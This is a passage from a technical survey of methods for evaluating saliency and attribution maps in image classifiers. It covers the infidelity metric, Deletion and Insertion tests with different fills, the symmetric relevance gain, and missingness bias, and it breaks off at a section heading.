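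If $\sigma$ is small, the test checks little beyond completeness. The table compares the equal-score map with a map of zeros, which predicts no drop.

| $\sigma$ | Equal-score map | Map of zeros | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 13.74 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.205 | 14.53 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 18.94 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 5.11 | 34.69 | 14.7% |

At $\sigma = 0.2$, a map with no information about which pixel matters removes almost 99% of the error. Stronger noise makes this lack of information easier to detect but takes the images further outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Around mid-grey, about 1% of values fall outside that range at $\sigma = 0.2$ and 32% at $\sigma = 0.5$. Around black, half the values are negative at any strength. Yeh and colleagues don't state the $\sigma$ they used.

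Some later tests keep the name "infidelity" but add the noise to the photograph. Martino and Tschiatschek use 50 draws with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the example code in Captum's *Metrics* documentation uses 0.003. Here $I = \varepsilon$, there is no reference, and the same derivation gives

$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x - \varepsilon)].$$

Additive noise tests how the classifier responds to faint speckle on an intact photograph, and by construction it favours the version of SmoothGrad that doesn't multiply by the image. A paper that reports only "infidelity with Gaussian noise" could mean this test or one that uses a noisy reference. Sarpong and Commey want studies to state the perturbation distribution behind an attribution, and studies should also state it for infidelity scores.

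The score's error also depends on the number of draws. Yeh and colleagues used 1,000 per image, while Captum and Quantus both default to 10. For the equal-score map, the standard error is about 4% of the score with 1,000 draws and 45% with 10. Averaging over many photographs reduces this error, but a single photograph's score is close to useless with 10 draws.

### The centre, the scale and the multiplier

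Yeh and colleagues suggest zero or the mean input for the centre $x_0$. In the three-pixel model, $\phi = w$ scores 0 with any centre. This is an advantage over Deletion, where changing the fill from black to grey reversed the best order. The centre still affects the scores of imperfect maps. Moving it from black to mid-grey raises the score of the equal-score map from 0.205 to 0.54. In a deep network, the centre also changes which map is best, because $g$ depends on where the noise images lie.

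**Scale.** Attribution methods produce numbers of very different sizes, so Yeh and colleagues multiply each map by a factor before scoring it:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(I\cdot\phi)\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(I\cdot\phi)^2\big]}.$$

Scaling multiplies the map by the factor that makes its infidelity as low as possible. Suppose the score is $x_1 x_2$, both pixels are 1, the reference is black and $\sigma = 0.2$. The gradient at the photograph is $(1, 1)$. It predicts an average drop of 2, while the true average is 1, and its infidelity is 1.08. Scaling reduces the infidelity to 0.02, the lowest that any map can reach.

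Scaling makes the comparison fairer to gradients, but it also removes most of the completeness requirement that motivated the test. With a fixed reference and scaling, practically every map scores 0. The factor can also be negative, so a map and its exact opposite get the same score, even though every pixel marked as raising the output in one is marked as lowering it in the other. Captum offers scaling as an option that is off by default.

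In the definition, $\phi_i$ is the change in score per unit of change in the pixel. A gradient is a rate of this kind. Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input already multiply by the pixel's value or its difference from the reference, so the test would multiply a second time. In the three-pixel model with $\sigma = 0.2$, the map $w$ scores 0. Multiplying the same weights by the pixels gives $(0.9, 1.6, 1.2)$, which scores 2.60, much worse than the uninformative equal-score map. Scaling lowers this to 0.08, which hides most of the mistake.

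Yeh and colleagues call the unmultiplied maps local and the multiplied ones global, and score the two separately. Captum can correct for the multiplication by dividing the perturbation by $x - x_0$. With noise, this division gives very large values wherever a pixel is close to the reference. For global maps, Captum's documentation recommends perturbations that either remove a pixel or leave it unchanged.

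### Removing squares

For global maps, Yeh and colleagues replace a randomly placed square of the image with the reference, which is zero in their experiments. The map's scores inside the square should add up to the resulting drop in the model's output. They chose squares because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain, and because an image has too many subsets of pixels to try them all.

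Unlike the noisy baseline, this version runs the classifier on the photograph with parts missing. The squares on ImageNet measured 10 to 30 pixels on a side, so even the largest covers less than 2% of a 224 by 224 image. Squares this small limit the damage to the image, but they never remove a large object.

Like Deletion with a black fill, square removal with a black reference can't detect that a map leaves out the black parts of the killer whale, and it even penalises a map that assigns them importance. The noisy baseline changes those pixels and tests their scores, but only in images that contain no whale. By default, Quantus computes "infidelity" by square removal with black patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which involves no noise.

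### What Yeh and colleagues measured

The researchers averaged infidelity, for which lower scores are better, over 50 images per dataset. They used the noisy baseline only on handwritten digits because they considered single-pixel changes more meaningful in greyscale than in colour. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods in the table, is a modified gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network.

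| Map | Digits, noisy baseline | Digits, squares | CIFAR-10, squares | ImageNet, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 1.84 | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.75 | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.52 | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.13 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | not tested | 1.20 | 5.78 | not tested |
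| Best map for the test | 0.51 | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The last row scores best by construction, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove that Occlusion is optimal when pixels are removed one at a time, the gradient when single pixels change by tiny amounts, and SHAP when subsets are removed with the right probabilities. So infidelity has the same matching problem as Deletion, except that the method is matched to the perturbation instead of the fill.

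The smoothing result is more informative because SmoothGrad wasn't designed for either test. It lowered the plain gradient's noisy-baseline score by more than half, but too much smoothing made the score worse again.

Scores from different columns aren't comparable, because infidelity is in squared units of the classifier's output. ImageNet's scores may be low only because small squares barely changed the output.

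Yeh and colleagues also checked infidelity against human judgment. They trained one network to classify birds and frogs from a picture and another to classify them from a caption beside the picture. Sixteen people looked at maps and guessed whether the network had used the picture or the caption. The participants were right 88% of the time with the lowest-infidelity map, compared with 47% for the gradient, 50% for SmoothGrad and 53% for Integrated Gradients.

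That is 28 correct answers out of 32, against 15, 16 and 17 for the three ordinary methods, which were indistinguishable from guessing. The perturbation removed exactly the left or right half of the image, which is the distinction people had to make. The experiment supports infidelity when the perturbation fits the question, but it provides no evidence about noise.

### Disagreement with Deletion and Insertion

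In the three-pixel model, the map $\phi = w$ has a perfect infidelity score but ranks the pixels 2, 3, 1, which is the worst possible order for Deletion with uniform replacement noise. Part of this conflict arises because infidelity multiplies the weights by the change in each pixel, while Deletion uses the ranking directly.

The connection is looser in trained networks too. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues scored 14 attribution methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. Their metrics included both versions of infidelity, with scaling and 1,000 draws. Their noisy baseline was centred on zero, which was the dataset mean after rescaling.

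For each attribution method, they calculated the rank correlation between the scores from each pair of tests, then averaged over the methods. Most correlations between different tests were low, and they list infidelity among the tests that don't seem to measure the same thing as the others. The pattern was similar on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they report much the same for the other datasets, so the disagreement isn't limited to one kind of image.

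These correlations compare scores within one attribution method, so they don't show how often the best method by infidelity would differ from the best by Deletion. A photograph's infidelity also depends on how strongly the network responds to it, which can affect the correlation regardless of the map's quality. The comparison of methods provides more direct evidence. On the larger images, methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, did better on some tests, while methods with fine-grained maps, such as expected gradients, did better on others.

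Gevaert and colleagues also found that the methods' performance varied considerably between datasets. They recommend running the comparison on the data the maps are intended for.

### Whether one criterion is right

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these criteria can disagree even without noise or estimation error. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps on infidelity, using single-feature removal as the perturbation, and on two tests of each map's top two features.

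| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map scores best in one column. The map with perfect infidelity exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it comes last in the other two columns because features in this model interact, so the effect of removing two isn't the sum of their separate effects. The example proves that reversals are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are.

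Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a map alone doesn't determine how to interpret it as a description of the model. Infidelity treats the map's values as numerical predictions, while removal tests treat the map as a list of the features that matter most. They see no reason to call either interpretation correct in general and want researchers to justify their choice by how people will use the explanation. On this view, infidelity suits a user who reads the values in a map as amounts, but most people who look at a heatmap only notice where it is bright.

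They apply the same standard to the reference. For notices explaining why a lender refused credit, they favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, since the notice should show where the application fell short. Counterfactual scans in medical imaging have a similar justification. It is harder to think of a user who needs to know why a photograph scores differently from Gaussian noise around black.

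## How much rankings change in practice when the fill changes

We can prove with a three-pixel model that a new fill may reverse a ranking, but we need tests on real networks to learn how often this happens. Several research groups have run such tests by scoring the same attribution maps with different fills. Their results depend partly on whether they measured which method has the best average score, how consistent the ranking is from one photograph to the next, or how much better the methods score than a random ranking of pixels. A new fill can change any of these without necessarily changing the others.

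### Average colour against random colours

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues ran one of the early comparisons of fills in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They used all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and a small convolutional network that classified 86% of those images correctly. One at a time, they overwrote 100 pixels in each image, about 10% of the total, with either the average colour of the dataset or a random colour for each pixel.

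The comparison included four attribution methods: the size of the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the score back through the network and gives no pixel a negative value. It also included an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the network.

When the most relevant pixels were removed first, Gradient×Input ranked highest if they were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP ranked highest if they were replaced with random colours. The plain gradient tied with deep Taylor decomposition when the fill was the average colour, but was clearly ahead when the fill was random. The test used so many images that the confidence intervals were very narrow, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

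The network received standardised inputs, so the implicit reference of Gradient×Input matched the average colour, which can explain why the method won with that fill. But a linear model can't explain why it lost with random colours. Random colours over the full range average to mid-grey, close to the average colour of CIFAR-10, so a linear model would have ranked the methods almost identically with both fills.

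Tomsett and colleagues suggest an explanation based on edges instead. If you paint every pixel along the outline of a ship grey, the outline remains with a different contrast, while random colours break it up. Consistent with this, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, which both highlight outlines, scored better with random colours than with the average colour.

Removing the least relevant pixels first gave the same ranking whatever the fill, but this ranking was close to the reverse of the other one. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and Gradient×Input came last. A test that ranks an edge detector near the top is not measuring what the network used, even if its rankings are stable.

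This odd result has two likely causes. Maps that highlight outlines give low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas removes little information. Gradient×Input and SHAP also produce negative scores, so the test began with the pixels that supposedly counted against the class. Removing them should raise the network's confidence, but that was already above 99% on 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%, both methods did better than a random ranking.

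### Agreement between photographs

An average over 10,000 images can hide a lot of disagreement. To measure it, Tomsett and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each image and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether different raters agree. Here each image acts as a rater. The formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than random ones would.

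The scale is easier to read with only two methods. Suppose one of them wins on a share $p$ of a large number of images. Two randomly chosen images then disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, while random rankings would disagree half the time, so

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{2p(1-p)}{1/2} = (2p-1)^2.$$

With two methods, an alpha of 0.48 means that the better one ranks higher on about 85% of the images, and an alpha of 0.22 means about 73%. The conversion isn't exact for more than two methods, but it helps in interpreting the numbers below.

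| Removal order and number of pixels | Methods ranked | Alpha, average colour | Alpha, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 20 | Four methods and edge detector | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Most relevant first, 100 | Four methods and edge detector | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Most relevant first, 100 | Four methods only | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 20 | Four methods and edge detector | 0.05 | 0.13 |
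| Least relevant first, 100 | Four methods and edge detector | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Least relevant first, 100 | Four methods only | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Filling with random colours cut the agreement by about half or more when the most relevant pixels were replaced first. All the agreement values are well below 0.65, a common threshold for reliable ratings. The highest, 0.48, is partly due to the edge detector, which was easy to rank because it was consistently near the bottom.

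Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the randomness of the colours may have lowered the agreement, which is plausible because an image's score depends on its particular noise draw. Averaging several draws per image would show how much of the drop comes from this, but they don't report doing so. Randomness can't be the only factor, because agreement rose with random colours when the least relevant pixels were replaced first. They found this rise hard to explain, but it may have happened because the average colour barely changes a patch of even colour, so the test has little to measure, while random colours do change such patches.

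A test that needs no fill can produce higher agreement. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) put four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two of them from the class to be explained, and measured how much of the map's positive attribution fell on those two. With a ResNet50, alpha was 0.71 for ImageNet classes and 0.88 for an easy set of cats and sports cars. It stayed below 0.6 with VGG11. These figures come from other networks and attribution methods, so they are only a rough comparison. The test is also easier, since a map can score well by finding the right photograph without finding the right pixels in it.

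### Scores can correlate while rankings reverse

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the images that scored well with one fill scored well with the other. The rank correlation for the four attribution methods ranged from 0.58 for deep Taylor decomposition to 0.77 for SHAP, and it was 0.57 for the edge detector.

Gevaert and colleagues made a similar comparison on ImageNet, using the average colour, a blur and uniform noise as fills. They averaged each figure over the attribution methods they tested.

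| Test, in order of relevance | Average colour and blur | Average colour and noise | Blur and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Insertion | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

They conclude that different fills mostly give redundant information, and recommend choosing one that suits the data over running the test with many. They also found that the fill generally made little difference to Krippendorff's alpha. These findings seem to support using a single fill for Deletion, where the correlations are high, but are less reassuring for Insertion with noise. Their Deletion test overwrote at most 15% of the pixels, so its images were still mostly photograph, while Insertion starts from a canvas that is all fill.

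The high Deletion figures may partly reflect weak noise. If the noise was drawn between 0 and 1 after rescaling, it was nearly a flat grey, which would help explain why it behaved like the average colour.

As in the comparison with infidelity, correlations within one attribution method don't show which method wins. They can be perfect even when the better method changes, as in this invented example with Deletion scores, where lower is better:

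| Method and fill | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, grey or noise | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Method B, grey | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Method B, noise | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Each method's scores correlate perfectly between the two fills, but method A wins on every photograph with grey and method B wins on every photograph with noise. So the results of Gevaert and colleagues don't contradict studies in which the order of the methods changed, because they show only that the fill has a limited effect on which photographs are hard.

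### Eleven fills on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues tested the widest range of fills. They used eleven, two of which are noise, to score 14,000 attribution maps for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The Deletion ranking changed so much from fill to fill that a researcher could often have chosen one that favored a particular method.

The Insertion ranking was much steadier, but Picard and colleagues don't treat this as a sign of reliability because they attribute it to how unnatural most Insertion images are. They repeated the test with nine fills and 6,000 maps on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Deletion was as unstable as before, and Insertion depended on the fill much more than it had on the ResNet50. They suspect that the difference between the networks comes from the transformer's architecture or the way its training images were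 altered.

The size of these changes is hard to judge because the paper shows the rankings in charts and gives no measure of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha. In a chart of ranks, a swap between two methods looks the same whether their scores differ by 0.001 or 0.1. The size of the experiment is also unclear. The paper mentions more than 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 photographs, which would produce more than 30,000 maps if every method were applied to every photograph.

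Still, the experiment covers far more fills than Tomsett and colleagues did, on larger photographs and two modern kinds of network. In both studies, the order of methods under Deletion depends on the fill.

### Subtracting Deletion from Insertion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to make the rankings agree. They tested six attribution methods and a random ranking on 100 ImageNet photographs, removing whole regions at a time. They used five fills:

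- the average colour of the dataset
- pieces of a random training photograph
- a single colour sampled from the photograph itself
- values that a simple algorithm estimates from the surrounding pixels
- values that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, paints in

They combined these with four region counts, from 25 to 5,000, and two differently trained ResNet50 networks. This made 40 versions of the test, none of which used noise.

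The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant regions went first, and 23 when the least relevant went first. The changes affected the top of the ranking too, as three of the methods show:

| Fill | Removal order | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | Most relevant first | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient |
| Training photographs | Least relevant first | LRP | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
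| Diffusion model | Most relevant first | LRP | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least relevant first | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient |

Changing only the fill moved Integrated Gradients from best to worst when the most relevant regions were removed first, and from worst to best when the least relevant regions were removed first.

The 17 and 23 rankings came from varying the number of regions and the network as well as the fill. Blücher and colleagues checked how well each choice predicted whether a ranking would resemble the most common one. When the most relevant regions went first, the fill and the number of regions were equally good predictors, each with a correlation of 0.57. The network was a much weaker predictor, at 0.23. The score of a random ranking was a better predictor than any of the three, at 0.79.

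That score is the key to their proposal. Let $R$ be the average class probability when regions disappear in random order. It is low for a harsh fill, which ruins the photograph whichever regions it covers, and high for a gentle one. An attribution method is useful only to the extent that it improves on $R$. Its improvement on each test is

$$G_{\text{del}} = R - \mathrm{Del}, \qquad G_{\text{ins}} = \mathrm{Ins} - R,$$

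where $\mathrm{Del}$ and $\mathrm{Ins}$ are the Deletion and Insertion scores with the same fill. Deletion can't go below 0, so $G_{\text{del}}$ is at most $R$. Insertion can't go above 1, so $G_{\text{ins}}$ is at most $1 - R$. With a harsh fill and $R = 0.1$, Deletion leaves only 0.1 in which to tell the methods apart, and Insertion leaves 0.9. A gentle fill with $R = 0.6$ leaves 0.6 and 0.4.

The experiments fit this reasoning. Across the 40 versions, the spread between the methods' curves had a correlation with $R$ of 0.88 for Deletion and −0.92 for Insertion.

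Adding the two improvements gives the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = G_{\text{del}} + G_{\text{ins}} = \mathrm{Ins} - \mathrm{Del}.$$

$R$ cancels, and the highest possible value is 1 for any fill. A random ranking scores 0 on average. The measure is essentially the ABPC of Samek and colleagues. Blücher and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and note that later researchers hadn't adopted ABPC.

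With the symmetric relevance gain, the number of different rankings fell to 7, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The scores also became steadier. For LRP, the variance over the 40 versions was 0.0110 for the Deletion gain, 0.0128 for the Insertion gain and 0.0005 for their sum. These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains, so when a change of fill lowered one, it raised the other by almost the same amount.

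Blücher and colleagues also used the gain to check how much a method benefits when its fill matches the test's. They computed Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, with several ways of removing regions. When the test estimated missing pixels from their surroundings, Shapley maps made with the same fill scored 0.47. Those made with the average colour scored 0.40, the lowest of the Shapley versions, and LRP scored 0.35. The matching fill scored 0.07 higher than the average colour, but every Shapley version scored higher than LRP.

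### The reply from Picard and colleagues

Picard and colleagues tested the symmetric relevance gain with ten fills and twelve attribution methods, again on 14,000 maps for a ResNet50. The ranking still changed with the fill, and they judge the gain to be as unstable as Deletion and Insertion. They think the earlier study got a different result because it left out the fills that remove the most information.

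This can only be part of the explanation. Fills that estimate or paint in missing content are gentle, but Blücher and colleagues found that pieces of training photographs made the class probability fall steeply, because the network received parts of two conflicting pictures. Both studies included the average colour as a fill.

The three-pixel model suggests another reason. With any one fill, a linear model's Insertion and Deletion sums always add up to the same total. The gain is therefore that total minus twice the Deletion sum, and it ranks the methods exactly as Deletion does. These are the sums for the orders that were best and worst with black:

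| Order of pixels | Fill | Insertion | Deletion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | Black | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Black | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Uniform noise | 10.1 | 11.5 | −1.4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Uniform noise | 11.7 | 9.9 | 1.8 |

The top-ranked method still changes with the fill, even when one curve is subtracted from the other. Subtraction removes only the effects that a fill has equally on both curves, such as general damage to the image. The scores still depend on whether the photograph is compared with black or with mid-grey.

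The five fills of Blücher and colleagues differ greatly in harshness but much less in average colour. Training photographs have the same average colour as the dataset, and the other three fills take their colours from the photograph or its surroundings. The gain should work best in this situation. The ten fills in the reply probably varied more in both respects, and included artificial textures that a network may respond to in its own way.

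Comparing more methods also makes some change in the ranking more likely, even if each pair is equally stable. Six methods and a random ranking form 21 pairs that could swap places, while twelve methods form 66. Picard and colleagues had also found that Insertion rankings were steady on this network but Deletion rankings were not, so a score that takes the difference between the two could easily be unstable as well. Running the original six methods with the ten new fills would show how much of the disagreement comes from the fills, but neither group reports this.

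I would not throw the gain out on this evidence.

 

The gain clearly removes one source of disagreement, the harshness of the fill, and it costs only one extra run of the test.

Researchers who report Insertion minus Deletion don't always get this benefit, because the random ranking's scores cancel only when both tests use the same fill. Schinagl and colleagues report the difference as a measure of faithfulness, and so do Møller and colleagues, who use zero as the fill for Deletion and a blur for Insertion. If $R$ is 0.1 for the zero fill and 0.6 for the blur, a method can improve on the random ranking by at most 0.1 on Deletion and 0.4 on Insertion, for a total of 0.5. If both tests used the same fill, the maximum would be 1.0. Reversing the usual pairing, with the blur for Deletion and zero for Insertion, would separate the methods better.

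### When a random ranking does just as well

With the harshest fills in the study by Blücher and colleagues, the random ranking beat established attribution methods. One possible reason is that random rankings scatter the removed pixels, which can lower the score a lot even when those pixels are unimportant. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) ran a removal test on the network VGG-16 with both a zero fill and random noise, and attributed the fall in the score to isolated pixels as well as to lost information.

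The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the gap to a random ranking can vary. Their classifier sorted scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and they tested it on 116 scans. Besides their black, white and darkest-value fills, they tried attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore a patch instead of repainting it. These are the Deletion scores, where lower is better:

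| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (both versions) | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The random ranking scored within the range of the methods when patches were filled with black, but the best methods were 0.176 ahead of it with attention masking. A classifier that gave every scan the same three probabilities would average about 0.33 over the three classes, so a random score of 0.355 suggests that the network lost nearly all its ability to distinguish the classes after the first few black patches, and that the order of the remaining patches hardly mattered.

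In Poolpol and colleagues' table, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM took the top two places in all four columns, and their confidence intervals overlapped every time. The lower places changed a little, also by small margins. The test's ability to distinguish a good map from a random one changed substantially. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the rankings depend strongly on how patches are removed.

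They also write that the methods perform much like a random ranking when a fixed intensity replaces the patches. This is true for black but not for white, where Grad-CAM was 0.077 ahead of the random ranking and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. So a fill outside the normal range of the data doesn't always make the test useless, and a researcher has to run the random ranking to find out whether it does.

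A choice unrelated to the fill had a larger effect on Grad-CAM. Averaging its maps over all three classes, so that they no longer explained one particular diagnosis, raised its Deletion score with attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475. This moved it from joint first to close to the random ranking.

The study covers only one network and one task, and its classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. The scores for GMAR with attention masking are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 0.445 and 0.447 for what appears to be the same test. With those figures, GMAR would rank last instead of HiResCAM.

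Poolpol and colleagues did not test noise as a fill. Noise drawn from the normal range of intensities would avoid the extreme values of their black and white fills, but it would add a texture that no scan contains. Its gap to the random ranking therefore can't be predicted from these four columns.

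## What models see in noise and blank images

In the breast MRI study, black patches damaged the classifier's predictions so badly that a random ranking scored about as well as the real maps. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) explains that such results are hard to interpret because a falling score doesn't show whether the network lost information it needed or reacted to an unfamiliar image.

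### Lost information or an unfamiliar image

To see how large the second effect could be, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of what a network needs to classify the photographs. Only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost were due to missing information.

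They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features, so the worst ranking looked good.

The model in this example probably did use the uninformative features, because all 16 features contained the same strong noise signal. Suppose one feature is $s + n$, where $s$ determines the label and $n$ is noise, and another is just $n$. A model can subtract the second from the first and recover $s$ exactly. The second feature contains no information about the label by itself, but setting it to zero leaves the model with $s + n$. The best linear model for the artificial data also uses this kind of subtraction, so part of the drop in accuracy correctly reflects the model's use of these features.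 A new model can do without the 12 uninformative features because the four informative ones are enough to cancel the noise.

Sturmfels and colleagues respond to the objection that removal tests use unfamiliar images by pointing out that Integrated Gradients also runs the network on unnatural images, along the path from its reference. Anyone who rejects the tests for this reason should therefore doubt many attribution methods too. This doesn't make the tests sounder, because if the method and the test both run the network on noise, their results may agree about how it behaves on noise but reveal little about how it classifies photographs.

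### Predictions for an image with nothing in it

A fill should contain no evidence for any class. Picard and colleagues checked this by giving a ResNet50 images made entirely of fill. The network confidently predicted particular classes for most of the fills. If the fills had contained no evidence, its logits (the raw class scores it converts to probabilities) would have been almost equal.

An ImageNet network has no "nothing here" class, and its 1,000 probabilities have to add up to 1, so it always has a top answer. That doesn't explain the confidence, because equal logits would give every class a probability of only 0.1%. For one class to reach 50% while the others stay equal, its logit has to be about 6.9 higher than theirs. A gap that large means the network's features respond to the fill much as they would to an object.

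A fill's effect on a removal test depends on the photograph. If a network classifies the fill as a curtain, Deletion can still work reasonably well on a photograph of a goldfinch, because the goldfinch score still falls. On a photograph of a curtain, the curtain score may stay high however good the map is, because the network classifies the fill as a curtain too.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that training determines how a network responds to inputs like its training data, but has much less influence on how it responds to other inputs. Its output on those inputs depends heavily on its random initial weights and the settings its designers chose. Two networks that agree on every photograph could therefore make different predictions for the same noise image.

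Hase and colleagues give an example from text. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation method "removes" a word by replacing it with a special mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in the task's training data, so the model's output for it can't come from that data. Yet every explanation compares the model's output for the real word with its output for the symbol. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned, not chance effects of its starting weights.

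The argument probably applies more strongly to noise than to black. Photographs contain shadows and dark objects, so training partly shapes how a network responds to black patches, but they almost never contain independent random colours at every pixel. Running the same noise images through several networks that differ only in their starting weights would show how much the predictions vary. Hase and colleagues experimented on text models, so the size of this effect for image fills remains open.

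### Missingness bias

Networks also make systematic errors when only part of the image is missing, a problem Jain and colleagues named missingness bias. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the squares a few at a time. They compared a ResNet50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They painted the removed squares black for the ResNet50 and left them out of the input for ViT-S, which can skip squares.

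When half of each photograph was covered with black squares, the ResNet50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network was classifying the pattern of black squares, which looks a bit like a crossword.

They also measured how closely each changed prediction was related to the original one, using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet50's new predictions were largely irrelevant to the photograph, but the transformer's stayed related. For a photograph of a flatworm, the transformer predicted either "flatworm" or "sea slug", while the ResNet50's predictions included "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling".

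The order of removal made surprisingly little difference. The ResNet50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first, so the loss of relevant image content is unlikely to be the main cause of those changes.

Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the dataset's average colour, with one random colour per image, and with noise, which gave every pixel a random colour. All three results closely matched those for black, so the bias remained. Blur reduced the bias, but the class of a fully blurred photograph was often still recognisable. Very large squares also reduced it, perhaps because they create fewer edges for the same missing area.

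The main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing squares, so they also tested the transformer with squares painted black. It still had much less bias than the ResNet50, though more than when they left the squares out. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself.

Transformers aren't immune, however. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels as a tumour. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after removal. If $p_c$ is the share of intact images that it assigns to class $c$, and $p'_c$ is the share after removal, the bias is

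$$\sum_c p'_c \ln \frac{p'_c}{p_c}.$$

If the network labels half the intact scans healthy and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. If the two proportions are equal, it is 0. The measure can miss serious errors, because a network that swapped the two labels on every scan would also score 0 if the classes were equally common.

Sridhar and colleagues found that a linear correction to the network's outputs removed much of the bias and improved accuracy on masked inputs. Such a correction can't restore evidence missing from the outputs, so the network must still have been responding to the tumour while the black squares pushed its answer towards "healthy".

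### What the bias does to maps and tests

Jain and colleagues also studied LIME, an attribution method that switches regions of an image on and off. They made LIME maps for the ResNet50 with eight reference colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed hardly more than random maps would.

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the maps fixed and tested them by removing the top-ranked squares. Each photograph had four maps: the network's own LIME map, one from a network of the same design with different starting weights, one from the other kind of network, and a random one. On the ResNet50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own map did best, followed by the map from the network of the same design.

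The ResNet50 result could mean that LIME's maps were poor, that the test couldn't distinguish good maps from poor ones, or both. LIME and the test both relied on the network's responses to blacked-out squares, so this experiment alone can't establish which is true.

### Measuring removal and familiarity

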